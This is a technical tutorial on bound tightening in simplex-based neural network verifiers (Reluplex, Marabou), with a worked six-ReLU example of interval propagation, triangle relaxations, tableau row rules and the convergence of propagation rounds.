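# Bound tightening and deduction in simplex-based neural network verifiers

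## The verification query and where bounds enter it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network never produces an output that violates a stated property, or finding an input for which it does. A verifier must cover a continuous range of inputs, which testing individual samples cannot do, so it encodes the network as a set of constraints and searches for a solution. One family of verifiers bases this search on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) started this family with a tool of the same name. Its main descendant is Marabou, which began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex.

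The search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, it stays manageable largely because of proved bounds on neuron values. A neuron's bounds are numbers l and u such that its value lies between l and u in every solution the search could still find.

### What a query asks

A query consists of a network, bounds on its inputs, and a condition on its outputs, which is the negation of the property the user wants to verify. In *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) asks whether some input x satisfies φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(N(x)), where N is the network, φ describes the allowed inputs and ψ the desired outputs. If such an x exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds for every allowed input.

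So an UNSAT result means that the property holds. This convention extends well beyond Marabou. In the annual competition for these tools, each specification defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification has no solution (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. Among other properties, they proved that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The matching query restricts the inputs to distant aircraft and requires the output to be a different advisory. For an image classifier, the usual query lets each pixel change by at most ε and requires another class to score at least as high as the original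 one.

### The network as constraints

These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU neuron two variables. The pre-activation b is the input to the ReLU, a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, and the post-activation f is the output, so f = max(0, b). With b and f as separate variables, only the ReLU constraints in the network are nonlinear.

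A small network shows all of this with numbers that fit on a page. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two layers of three ReLUs:

- First layer: b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, b3 = x1 + x2 + 2
- Second layer: b4 = f1 + f2 − 3.5, b5 = f1 − 0.5 f3 + 1.5, b6 = f1 + f2 − 2.5
- Outputs: y = f4 + f6 and z = f5

The property is that y stays below 0.25, so the query is whether y ≥ 0.25 is possible. There is no condition on the second output, z.

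We can show by hand that this query is UNSAT. If b1 and b2 are both positive, f1 + f2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, f1 + f2 is either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2. So b4 is at most −1.5 and b6 is at most −0.5, both ReLUs output zero, and y is always 0. A verifier has to reach such conclusions mechanically, on networks far too large to check this way.

### Phases, case splits and the search tree

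A ReLU has two linear pieces, or phases. In the active phase, b ≥ 0 and f = b; in the inactive phase, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. The two agree at b = 0. Fixing a phase for every ReLU makes the query a linear problem, which simplex can decide.

A case split divides a query into two subqueries, one for each phase of a chosen ReLU. Repeated splits form a tree in which each node is a search state, made up of the original query and the splits so far. The query is UNSAT only if every leaf is UNSAT. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ leaves, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues also proved the verification problem NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that avoids exponential growth on all networks.

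The Reluplex paper found that a verifier can often put off the worst case, in which it splits on every ReLU. Reluplex lets a candidate assignment temporarily violate ReLU constraints, repairs the violated pairs one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when the number of repairs to it exceeds a threshold. On the paper's toy example, a network of two ReLUs that returns its input unchanged, Reluplex reached SAT without splitting. Bounds offer a second way to avoid splits. Suppose a ReLU's input b has lower bound l and upper bound u. If the verifier proves l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active in every remaining solution, and if it proves u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive. In either case the ReLU is called fixed. A ReLU whose bounds straddle zero is unfixed, and only unfixed ReLUs can need a split.

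### Reading a simplex row

Simplex stores the linear equations in a tableau. Each row writes one variable, called basic, as a linear combination of the others, called non-basic. For the first layer of the running network the rows could be

b1 = x1 + x2  b2 = x1 − x2  b3 = x1 + x2 + 2

with b1, b2 and b3 basic and the inputs non-basic. (A real tableau has no constants; the solver moves the 2 into the bounds of an extra variable.) The algorithm keeps a current value for every variable. It may change the non-basic values freely, and the basic ones then follow from their rows.

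When a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex swaps it with a non-basic variable from its row, an operation called a pivot. Swapping b1 with x1 turns the first row into x1 = b1 − x2, and substituting that into the others gives b2 = b1 − 2·x2 and b3 = b1 + 2. The solutions stay the same, but the rows now relate different variables. For instance, the last row relates two neurons, b1 and b3, without involving an input.

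Simplex also uses rows to detect that no solution exists. If a basic variable lies below its lower bound, and every non-basic variable in its row is already at the bound that makes the basic variable as large as possible, simplex reports UNSAT. This result depends only on the bounds in that row, so tighter bounds can lead to it sooner. Rows can also yield new bounds, since limits on all but one variable limit the remaining one.

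In current versions of Marabou, a case split changes only the bounds in the tableau. The paper on *PICID*, a tool built on Marabou (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), describes the encoding, which consists of a list of variables, a matrix of equations, vectors of lower and upper bounds, and a list of ReLU pairs. Each ReLU with input b and output f gets one extra variable, a = f − b, with lower bound 0. Setting the upper bound of a to 0 forces f = b, which is the active phase, and setting the upper bound of f to 0 gives the inactive phase. The solver therefore receives both case splits and derived bounds as bound updates.

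### Interval bounds for the running network

Interval propagation, the fastest way to bound neurons, computes each neuron's bounds from the numerical bounds of the previous layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights; the lower bound uses the reverse. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

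For b5 = f1 − 0.5 f3 + 1.5, with f1 in [0, 2] and f3 in [0, 4], the lower bound is 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the upper bound is 2 − 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The other bounds follow in the same way. The last column is for the relaxation derived below.

| ReLU | Bounds on b | Bounds on f | Phase | Upper edge of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | unfixed | f1 ≤ 0.5 b1 + 1 |
| 2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | unfixed | f2 ≤ 0.5 b2 + 1 |
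| 3 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | active | none needed, f3 = b3 |
| 4 | [−3.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | unfixed | f4 ≤ 0.125 b4 + 0.4375 |
| 5 | [−0.5, 3.5] | [0, 3.5] | unfixed | f5 ≤ 0.875 b5 + 0.4375 |
| 6 | [−2.5, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | unfixed | f6 ≤ 0.375 b6 + 0.9375 |

Interval propagation fixes one of the six ReLUs, which halves the worst-case number of leaves from 64 to 32. The output bound it gives, y in [0, 2], is far too loose to exclude y ≥ 0.25.

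The bounds are correct but loose because interval propagation keeps a range for each neuron and discards how neurons depend on the same inputs. The upper bound of 0.5 on b4 requires f1 = 2 and f2 = 2 together, but f1 = 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, and f2 = 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The bounds on b5 are loose for the same reason. In fact, b5 = 0.5·|x1 + x2| + 0.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so ReLU 5 is always active even though its interval bounds leave it unfixed.

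### The triangle relaxation

Bounds are also useful for ReLUs whose phase is not yet fixed. Simplex cannot handle f = max(0, b) directly, so at each search state a verifier can replace the constraint with linear inequalities that hold for every pair (b, f) allowed by the constraint and the current bounds. Tighter bounds allow tighter inequalities, so the linear problem more often has no solution. When it has none, the verifier can discard that state and all states below it.

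Take an unfixed ReLU with l < 0 < u. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing both segments is the triangle with those three corners, hence the name triangle relaxation. Two of its edges follow from the definition, because the maximum of 0 and b is at least as large as either:

f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b.

The third edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and since it passes through (l, 0),

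f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

The graph of a convex function lies on or below the chord between two of its points, so no true pair is lost. (The same formula in Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, has u + l in the denominator. That is a misprint: for ReLU 1 it would mean dividing by zero.)

Only the upper of the triangle's three edges depends on l and u. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, and its largest error, at b = 0, is −l·u/(u − l). For ReLU 1 the area is 2 and the largest error is 1, so the relaxation accepts f1 = 1 where the network would compute 0. If a verifier could show b1 ≤ 1 in some search state, the area would fall to 1 and the error to 2/3. If u falls to 0 or l rises to 0, the triangle collapses to a line segment and the ReLU is fixed. Fixing a phase is thus the limiting case of shrinking the triangle, and a tighter bound that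 doesn't reach zero still shrinks it.

### What loose bounds cost on this query

Suppose a verifier had only interval propagation and the triangle relaxation, and reran both after every split. At the root, one solution to the relaxation is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, f1 = f2 = 1.5, f6 = 0.5 and f4 = 0, which gives y = 0.5. This solution is spurious because b1 = b2 = 1, so true ReLUs would give f1 = f2 = 1. The verifier therefore has to split, say on ReLU 1.

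With ReLU 1 inactive, f1 = 0. Interval propagation gives b4 ≤ −1.5 and b6 ≤ −0.5, so y = 0 and the branch closes. With ReLU 1 active, f1 still ranges over [0, 2], the intervals for b4 and b6 do not change, and the relaxation still has solutions with y ≥ 0.25, so the verifier splits on ReLU 2. The inactive branch closes as before.

In the remaining state, both ReLUs are active. The linear equations alone then imply f1 + f2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so no solution has b6 above −0.5. But the triangles for ReLUs 4 and 6 still use the old upper bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, so they allow f4 = 0.25 and f6 = 0.75, which gives y = 1. Splitting on ReLU 6 rules out its active case, since b6 ≥ 0 is impossible. In its inactive case f6 = 0, but f4 can still reach exactly 0.25, which satisfies the query. Splitting on ReLU 4 then completes the proof.

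The proof takes four splits and five leaves. Deriving the bounds b4 ≤ 0 and b6 ≤ 0 at the root would have made the splits unnecessary, since those bounds force y = 0. The extra work is trivial on six neurons, but it recurs at every level of a tree with hundreds of unfixed ReLUs.

### A run of Marabou 2.0

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe how the tool puts these pieces in order.

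Marabou preprocesses each query once, at the start. It adds the auxiliary variables that turn case splits into bound updates, then repeatedly propagates bounds over all constraints, linear and non-linear. If this fixes a ReLU's phase, Marabou replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. Finally, it merges variables it finds to be equal and eliminates constant ones. In the running example, preprocessing removes ReLU 3 and merges f3 and b3 into one variable. Repeated propagation could be a bottleneck in the first version of Marabou, and Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure gave a speed-up of about 60 times. They also found that never adding equations after the start cut the simplex engine's running time by over 50%.

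The second stage is network-level reasoning. Simplex sees a flat list of equations with no notion of layers, so Marabou reconstructs the layered structure from the constraints, and skips this stage if the reconstruction fails. Whenever the search reaches a new state, Marabou runs an analysis over the layers with the latest bounds and passes any improvement straight back to the search. Wu and colleagues list seven analyses:

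1. Interval bound propagation: the layer-by-layer arithmetic shown above.
2. Symbolic bound propagation: carries linear expressions forward in place of plain numbers, so that shared inputs can cancel.
3. DeepPoly/CROWN, the default: gives each ReLU one linear lower and one linear upper bound and substitutes these backward until only inputs remain.
4. LP-based tightening: minimises and maximises each neuron's value with a linear program (LP) over the relaxed network.
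5. Forward-backward analysis: solves linear programs in both directions through the layers, so that the output condition also tightens hidden neurons.
6. MILP-based tightening: as in number 4, but with a mixed-integer linear program, which can keep ReLUs exact.
7. Iterative propagation: tries out the phases of individual ReLUs and repeats the round while new ones become fixed.

Numbers 4 to 7 call an external LP solver, in practice the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Marabou's package page lists Gurobi as an optional build setting that needs a licence (free for academics), so anyone who wants those four will probably have to compile Marabou themselves.

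The third stage is the search procedure, where DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default. DeepSoI adds up the current assignment's violations of the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero while staying inside the convex relaxation. If the total reaches zero, the assignment is a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total and runs the second stage again on the new state. The relaxation depends on the current bounds, so the second stage also determines how large a region DeepSoI has to search.

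Little in this layout had changed by 2026. The package page offers version 2.0.0, which uses DeepPoly for bounds and DeepSoI for the search. In May 2026, Shmuel and Katz also gave DeepPoly as the default. Their method replaces only the first tightening pass, with one that bounds a few selected neurons jointly. DeepPoly still does the later passes, because repeating the joint method would take too much computation. PICID changes the layout more, since Isac and colleagues hand the choice of phases to a SAT solver, a program for purely true-or-false problems, which learns from each refuted combination of phases and avoids repeating it. Marabou still handles the reasoning about numbers and bounds.

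Marabou's standing among verifiers has changed more than its design. Wu and colleagues report that it placed second overall in the 2023 competition and scored highest among the tools running on CPUs. It isn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on GPUs and combines case splitting with the same kind of bound propagation as Marabou's default analysis.

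## Tightening bounds from tableau rows and single ReLU constraints

Rows of the simplex tableau can relate variables from anywhere in the network and pass bounds between them in either direction, whereas interval propagation only passes bounds from inputs to outputs. Reluplex already used this kind of deduction in 2017, together with a few rules that link the input and output of a single ReLU. Both techniques take little computation, and neither requires information about the network's layers.

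### The two row rules

Take a row that writes the basic variable xi as the sum of Tij·xj over the non-basic variables xj. Let Σ₊ run over the non-basic variables with a positive coefficient and Σ₋ over those with a negative one. Katz and colleagues give two rules:

- **deriveLowerBound:** if l(xi) < Σ₊ Tij·l(xj) + Σ₋ Tij·u(xj), raise l(xi) to the right-hand side.
- **deriveUpperBound:** if u(xi) > Σ₊ Tij·u(xj) + Σ₋ Tij·l(xj), lower u(xi) to the right-hand side.

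(The paper prints the name "pos" for both sets of variables. The second should be "neg".)

The rules don't use the values simplex currently assigns to the variables, so they hold even when those values violate bounds. In any solution, xj is at least l(xj), so a term with a positive coefficient is at least Tij·l(xj). A term with a negative coefficient is smallest when xj is largest, so it is at least Tij·u(xj). Adding these minimums gives a lower bound on xi in every solution. Later pivots don't invalidate this bound, because a pivot only scales and adds rows, which leaves the set of solutions unchanged.

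On a row such as b4 = f1 + f2 − 3.5, the rules do the same arithmetic as interval propagation. They become more useful once simplex has pivoted. Swapping b1 with x1 produced the row b3 = b1 + 2. If the search now splits on ReLU 1 and takes the inactive phase, then b1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0. The pivoted row gives b3 ≤ 2, and therefore f3 ≤ 2, while the original row b3 = x1 + x2 + 2 still gives b3 ≤ 4. With f3 ≤ 2, b5 = f1 − 0.5 f3 + 1.5 is at least 0.5, so ReLU 5 is active, whereas with f3 ≤ 4 the lower bound on b5 stays at −0.5 and the phase of ReLU 5 remains unfixed.

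Row tightening also finds contradictions. If tightening makes a variable's lower bound exceed its upper bound, the current search state has no solution. This happens whenever simplex reports UNSAT, because deriveUpperBound then gives the basic variable an upper bound no greater than its current value, which is already below its lower bound. Row tightening can find the same contradiction earlier because it doesn't require simplex to move the row's other variables to their bounds first.

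A contradiction lets the solver undo the latest split, and sometimes more than one. Katz and colleagues describe a search eight splits deep in which the conflicting bounds follow from the fifth split, but the solver finds them only after the eighth. Splits six, seven and eight did not contribute to the conflict, so Reluplex can undo all three at once.

### Bounding every variable in a row, and the cost

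The two rules bound only the basic variable, but a row can be rearranged to solve for any variable with a non-zero coefficient, and the rules then bound that variable. For example, b6 = f1 + f2 − 2.5 becomes f1 = b6 − f2 + 2.5. If a split makes ReLU 6 in the second layer active, b6 is at least 0. Since f2 is at most 2, the lower bound of f1, in the first layer, tightens to 0.5.

A solver can bound all the variables in an equation from one sum instead of computing a separate sum for each. It moves everything to one side, f1 + f2 − b6 − 2.5 = 0, and computes the largest value M that the left side can take within the bounds. Here M = 2 + 2 − 0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The left side must equal zero, so no term can be more than 1.5 below its maximum. This gives f1 ≥ 0.5, f2 ≥ 0.5 and b6 ≤ 1.5. The smallest possible value of the left side gives the bounds in the other direction. Nachmanson and Bjorner (2017)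 use this idea in the row analyser of Z3, Microsoft's general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. The analyser handles the largest and smallest totals in the same loop and tries to bound the equation's variables in both directions. Integer programming solvers call such a total the row's activity.

For a row with k non-zero coefficients, the solver does k multiplications and about k additions per direction, whether it bounds one variable or uses the shared total to bound all of them. A pass over the whole tableau therefore takes time proportional to its number of non-zero coefficients.

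That number depends on how far the solver has pivoted. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the original equations contain 13,000 weights. Leaving aside auxiliary variables, the tableau has 305 rows and 305 non-basic variables. Each pivot substitutes one row into others, so the rows tend to gain nonzero coefficients. If every coefficient were nonzero, the tableau would hold about 93,000 of them, roughly seven times as many as the original equations.

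Katz and colleagues note that simplex implementations often tighten bounds sparingly because of the overhead. They judged the overhead worthwhile for Reluplex, where a new bound can eliminate a ReLU, but still limited it. After every pivot, Reluplex tightened bounds using the row of the variable that had just become basic, and it used the full tableau only once every few thousand pivots. In their ACAS Xu runs, after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, derived bounds often eliminated all the rest. This observation doesn't come from a comparison with tightening switched off, so it doesn't show how many of those ReLUs a different method would have fixed.

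### The same equations in a different basis

Pivoting preserves the solutions of the equations, but it can change the bounds that the rows yield. Suppose two splits have made ReLUs 1 and 2 inactive, so b1 ≤ 0 and b2 ≤ 0, and both inputs still range over [−1, 1]. The original rows, solved for x1, give

x1 = b1 − x2 ≤ 0 + 1 = 1 and x1 = b2 + x2 ≤ 0 + 1 = 1.

Neither improves on the input bound. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because x2 gets no tighter bound either.

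Now let simplex make both x1 and x2 basic. The rows become

x1 = 0.5 b1 + 0.5 b2 and x2 = 0.5 b1 − 0.5 b2.

The first gives x1 ≤ 0, which halves the range of x1. This bound follows from the two original rows together, but row tightening misses it because it looks at one row at a time. It bounds x1 using x2 = −1 in one row and x2 = 1 in the other, although x2 can't take both values at once. The pivots add the two rows, which cancels x2.

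The pivoted rows aren't always better than the original ones. Reluplex starts with no bounds on the pre-activations of hidden neurons, so the row x1 = 0.5 b1 + 0.5 b2 has two unbounded terms and gives no bounds, while the original rows immediately give b1 and b2 the range [−2, 2]. Each rule keeps a new bound only if it is tighter, so a solver can apply the rules to both sets of rows, and the only drawback is the extra time.

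### Original equations, current tableau and inverted basis

The builder of a verifier can choose which rows to use for tightening bounds. The original equations can be written as A·x = 0, with one row of the matrix A per equation. B is the square matrix made of the columns of A that belong to the basic variables, and B⁻¹ is its inverse. The current tableau is B⁻¹A, so each tableau row is a weighted sum of the original equations, with weights from the matching row of B⁻¹. For the equations b1 − x1 − x2 = 0 and b2 − x1 + x2 = 0, with x1 and x2 basic, the first row of B⁻¹ is (−0.5, −0.5). Multiplying both equations by −0.5 and adding them gives x1 − 0.5 b1 − 0.5 b2 = 0, the row used earlier to prove x1 ≤ 0.

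Tightening on the original equations needs only the matrix A. Its rows are sparse and never change, and pivoting adds no rounding error to them. But each row covers only one neuron and its immediate inputs, so bounds spread through the network one layer at a time.

Tightening on the current tableau uses combinations of equations that may span several layers. Many simplex implementations, including Marabou's, store A and a factorised form of B instead of this tableau, and compute a row when they need it. For example, Gurobi's *GRBBinvRowi* routine returns one row of B⁻¹A. The row of a variable that has just entered the basis is a natural candidate for tightening, because it is new and simplex may have already computed most of it for the pivot.

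A solver can instead compute all rows of the current basis at once by forming B⁻¹ explicitly and multiplying it by A. For an ACAS Xu network, however, B⁻¹ alone has 305 rows and 305 columns, and it is out of date after the next pivot.

Rounding errors can accumulate in tableau rows over many pivots, and a bound derived from a wrong coefficient may be wrong too. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original one if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most of their experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. They say these checks and rebuilds increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

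Marabou uses the original equations in preprocessing, and since the first release its row tightener has also used the equations that arise as simplex runs. Wu and colleagues do not say how version 2.0 forms those rows or whether it ever inverts the basis explicitly to do so, so anyone who needs to control this will have to read the row tightener's source code. For speed, the Marabou README recommends a build in which Gurobi solves the linear programs instead of the built-in simplex engine. Gurobi then holds the current tableau, and Marabou would have to get the rows from it.

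### What a single ReLU contributes

Tableau rows don't encode the constraint f = max(0, b), so separate ReLU rules use it to tighten bounds. These rules are easiest to state with the auxiliary variable a = f − b, which Marabou adds for each ReLU. Since f is the positive part of b, a is the negative part, max(0, −b), so at most one of f and a can be above zero.

| Known bound | What follows |
|---|---|
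| b ≤ u | f ≤ max(0, u) and a ≥ max(0, −u) |
| b ≥ l | f ≥ max(0, l) and a ≤ max(0, −l) |
| f ≤ u | b ≤ u |
| f ≥ l, with l > 0 | b ≥ l and a = 0, so the ReLU is active |
| a ≤ u | b ≥ −u |
| a ≥ l, with l > 0 | b ≤ −l and f = 0, so the ReLU is inactive |

The first two lines propagate bounds forward through the ReLU, and the others propagate them backward. An upper bound on f always bounds b from above, but a lower bound on f constrains b only when it is positive, because f ≥ 0 holds for every ReLU. A lower bound of zero on b is enough to fix the phase, since both phases give f = 0 when b = 0. Each rule takes constant time.

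Some of these bounds also follow from the row f − b − a = 0, but the row is a weaker constraint than the ReLU. In his 2026 tutorial, Isac uses a small query in which b1 lies in [−1, 1], f1 in [0, 1] and a1 in [0, 2]. The row gives the upper bound of 2 on a1, because f1 − b1 could reach 1 − (−1) = 2 if f1 and b1 were independent. But the ReLU forces f1 = 0 when b1 = −1, and the second line of the table lowers the upper bound on a1 to 1.

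### Splits as bound updates

The auxiliary variable also lets Marabou perform a case split by updating a bound, setting a ≤ 0 for the active phase and f ≤ 0 for the inactive phase. Without it, the active phase would need the new equation f = b. According to Wu and colleagues, adding an equation takes a lot of computation because the solver must recompute the tableau from scratch.

Wu and colleagues explain the construction with a maximum of two variables, y = max(x1, x2). They add two variables, a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least 0. Since y equals x1 or x2, one of the new variables must be 0, and the case split fixes which one. A ReLU is the special case f = max(0, b). Its two differences are f − 0 = f and f − b, so only f − b needs a new variable.

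A single bound update is enough because the rules in the table derive b ≥ 0 from a ≤ 0, and b ≤ 0 from f ≤ 0.

Backtracking also gets simpler. A bound derived after a split holds only below that split, so the solver must discard it when it backtracks. If splits added equations, the solver would also have to save and restore the whole tableau. Marabou 2.0 saves only information such as variable bounds and phases, in data structures that return to their earlier contents on backtracking. The tableau can stay in whatever basis simplex has reached, because pivots are valid regardless of the splits. Wu and colleagues report drastically lower memory use, in addition to the cut of over 50% in the simplex engine's running time. Marabou's proof-producing mode uses the same idea, according to slides from FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design. It takes the bounds set by a split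 as new "ground bounds" and records how later bounds follow from them.

### One split in place of four

Rows and ReLU rules feed each other, and on the running query the combination is much stronger than interval propagation. Split on ReLU 6 first, and take the active phase, b6 ≥ 0. The original equations are enough here:

1. The row for b6 gives f1 ≥ 0.5 and f2 ≥ 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLUs 1 and 2 are active, with b1 ≥ 0.5 and b2 ≥ 0.5.
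2. The row b1 = x1 + x2 then gives x2 ≥ −0.5, and b2 = x1 − x2 gives x2 ≤ 0.5. Used in the other direction, the same two rows give b1 ≤ 1.5 and b2 ≤ 1.5, so f1 and f2 are at most 1.5.
3. Back at the row for b6, f1 and f2 must now be at least 1. The first-layer rows then force x2 = 0, which limits b1 and b2 to 1. So f1 + f2 ≤ 2 and b6 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts b6 ≥ 0.

In the inactive phase, f6 = 0, so y ≥ 0.25 requires f4 ≥ 0.25. ReLU 4 is therefore active with b4 ≥ 0.25, and its row gives f1 ≥ 1.75 and f2 ≥ 1.75. Both first-layer ReLUs are active again, but now one row requires x2 ≥ 0.75 and the other requires x2 ≤ −0.75.

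The proof takes one split and two leaves, compared with four splits and five leaves for interval propagation with triangles. It is smaller because it propagates bounds back towards the inputs. The different first split doesn't explain the gap, since the triangle relaxation still has solutions in both phases of ReLU 6. The solver also had to process the row for b6 twice in the active branch, so a solver that processed each row only once would have had to split further.

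### Correlations between neurons

Before any split, the same rules give no tighter bounds than interval propagation if they use only the original equations. The first-layer rows leave f1, f2 and f3 with their interval bounds. The rules then treat those three values as independent in every second-layer row, because they can use a correlation only if some row contains it.

Sometimes a row does. For b5 = f1 − 0.5 f3 + 1.5, interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. ReLU 3 is always active, so f3 = b3 = b1 + 2, and the auxiliary row for ReLU 1 says b1 = f1 − a1. Substituting both gives

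b5 = 0.5 f1 + 0.5 a1 + 0.5.

This is the tableau row for b5 in any basis where f1 and a1 are non-basic and b1 and b3 are basic. Both f1 and a1 are at least 0, so b5 ≥ 0.5 and ReLU 5 is fixed without a split. The upper bound also drops from 3.5 to 2.5, but stays above the true maximum of 1.5 because the row doesn't encode the fact that f1 and a1 are never both positive.

Simplex chooses pivots to repair variables that are out of bounds, not to reach this basis, so it may not find a row that exposes a useful correlation. For b4 = f1 + f2 − 3.5, no basis would help. The true maximum is −1.5, but the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, b1 = b2 = 1, f1 = f2 = 2 and a1 = a2 = 1 satisfies the first-layer equations, the auxiliary rows and every bound, and gives b4 = 0.5. The remaining neurons can also take values that fit. Every tableau row is a combination of equations that this point satisfies, so no row can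 prove an upper bound on b4 below 0.5. The point violates ReLU 1, which has an input of 1 and an output of 2, but the ReLU rules don't exclude it either, because they compare ranges and both values lie within theirs.

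## How often to tighten and when to stop

In the one-split proof above, the solver had to return to the row for b6 after tightening the first layer, because f1 and f2 had new bounds. Such returns are common, since a new bound on a variable affects every row and ReLU rule that contains it, and each improvement can lead to others. Verifiers therefore apply their rules in rounds, going through all the rules once per round, and need a criterion for stopping. Another round may fix ReLUs that the verifier would otherwise split on, or it may take time and yield only tiny improvements.

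### Why some passes need only one round

Interval propagation through a layered network needs only one round if it processes the layers in order. By the time it reaches b4, b5 and b6, the bounds on f1, f2 and f3 are final, so a second round would repeat the same arithmetic. A solver that works through a flat list of equations with the last layer first may need one round per layer.

More rounds become useful when bounds also propagate backward. In the one-split proof, the change that started at the row for b6 returned to that row through x2, which appears in the rows for both b1 and b2.

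*On feasibility based bounds tightening* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, 2012) cites a long-known result that propagation always finishes if the graph linking variables to constraints has no cycle like this. Fully connected networks have many such cycles because all neurons in a layer share the same inputs.

Propagation can also start again after it has reached a fixed point, when a case split adds a new bound or a pivot produces new rows. If the verifier includes triangle relaxations among its constraints, a tighter bound on b also changes the triangle's upper edge.

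### Rounds that never reach their limit

If x and y lie in [0, 1] and satisfy x = y and x = 0.9y, the second equation gives x ≤ 0.9, and the first then gives y ≤ 0.9. Every further round multiplies both upper bounds by 0.9, so after twenty rounds they are about 0.12. The only solution is x = y = 0, but in exact arithmetic the bounds don't reach 0 in any finite number of rounds. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding ends the process after about 7,000 rounds. A linear program that maximises x under both equations returns 0 at once, because it uses the equations together.

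Belotti and colleagues use a similar pair of equations, a·x1 = x2 and x1 = a·x2 with a > 1. Each round divides the upper bounds by a², so convergence is slower when a is closer to 1. They conclude that for any limit on the number of rounds, there is a problem and a tolerance for which propagation exceeds that limit.

If x and y start in [−1, 1] instead, both bounds of x approach zero, one from each side. A ReLU with input x then stays unfixed no matter how many rounds the solver runs, although its triangle becomes negligibly small.

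Tightening can also converge slowly on the running network if we change one constant. Suppose ReLU 6 is active and its row is b6 = f1 + f2 − 2.01 instead of f1 + f2 − 2.5. If f1 and f2 are both at least t, the first-layer rows put x2 between t − 1 and 1 − t, so b1 and b2 are at most 2 − t. The row for b6 then gives f1 ≥ 2.01 − (2 − t) = t + 0.01, and the same for f2. Each round therefore raises the lower bounds by 0.01, and it takes about 100 rounds to reach a contradiction. With the original constant, each round raises them by 0.5, and the third round finds the contradiction. With a constant of 2.000001, finding it would take about a million rounds.

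The best schedule for this state is to run only the first of those rounds and then simplex. The first round makes f1 and f2 positive, which fixes ReLUs 1 and 2 as active. The equations then combine to b6 = 2·x1 − 2.01, which is negative for every x1 up to 1, so simplex can report UNSAT after a few pivots.

### When propagation terminates

Over the integers, propagation on bounded ranges always terminates, because each round that changes anything removes at least one integer from some range. With n variables of at most d values each, this limits propagation to about n·d rounds, which can still be far too many. Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation*, give the example x < y and y < x with both variables between 0 and 10⁸. The constraints contradict each other, but the ranges shrink by one unit at a time, so propagation takes 10⁸ rounds to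 detect the contradiction. Bordeaux, Hamadi and Vardi (2007), in *An Analysis of Slow Convergence in Interval Propagation*, report that they could not avoid this slow convergence in program verification, and that it gets worse when the slow constraints belong to a larger system, since the solver may re-examine many other constraints between two reductions.

Verifiers work with real-valued variables, so ranges can keep shrinking by ever smaller amounts. They always approach a limit, because the rules only shrink ranges and tighter input ranges never produce looser output ranges. This limit is the largest box of ranges that no rule can shrink further. The order of the rules affects how fast propagation approaches this box, but not which box it approaches.

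Belotti and colleagues also prove that, for smooth operations, no finite number of rounds reaches the limit if every range starts with positive width, the interior of the starting box contains a solution, and some range shrinks to a single value in the limit. Roughly, this is because each step computes a variable's new range from other ranges that still have positive width, so the new range has positive width too. The equations x = y and x = 0.9 y on [−1, 1] meet these conditions. The ReLU rules fall outside the theorem because the ReLU isn't smooth at zero, and they can collapse a range in one step, since b ≤ 0 gives f = 0. The conditions are also hard to use as a warning, because checking them requires knowing the limit in advance.

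A better algorithm can't always replace repeated rounds of propagation. Bordeaux and colleagues proved in 2011 that deciding whether propagation over the integers ends with non-empty ranges is NP-complete, even when each constraint is a linear inequality in two variables. For constraints with a maximum, the form a ReLU takes, they showed that the problem is equivalent to one whose exact complexity is unknown but lies somewhere between polynomial and NP-complete. The limit of propagation is much easier to find when all variables are real and all constraints are linear.

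### Computing the limit with one linear program

Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, in *Feasibility-based bounds tightening via fixed points*, showed in 2010 that a single linear program gives the limit for linear constraints. Its unknowns are the bounds themselves, and its constraints require that no rule can improve them. For x = y and x = 0.9 y, the constraints on the upper bounds include

u(x) ≤ 0.9·u(y) and u(y) ≤ u(x).

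The program finds the largest box that meets these conditions by maximising the total width of all ranges. The two inequalities together give u(x) ≤ 0.9·u(x), so u(x) = 0.

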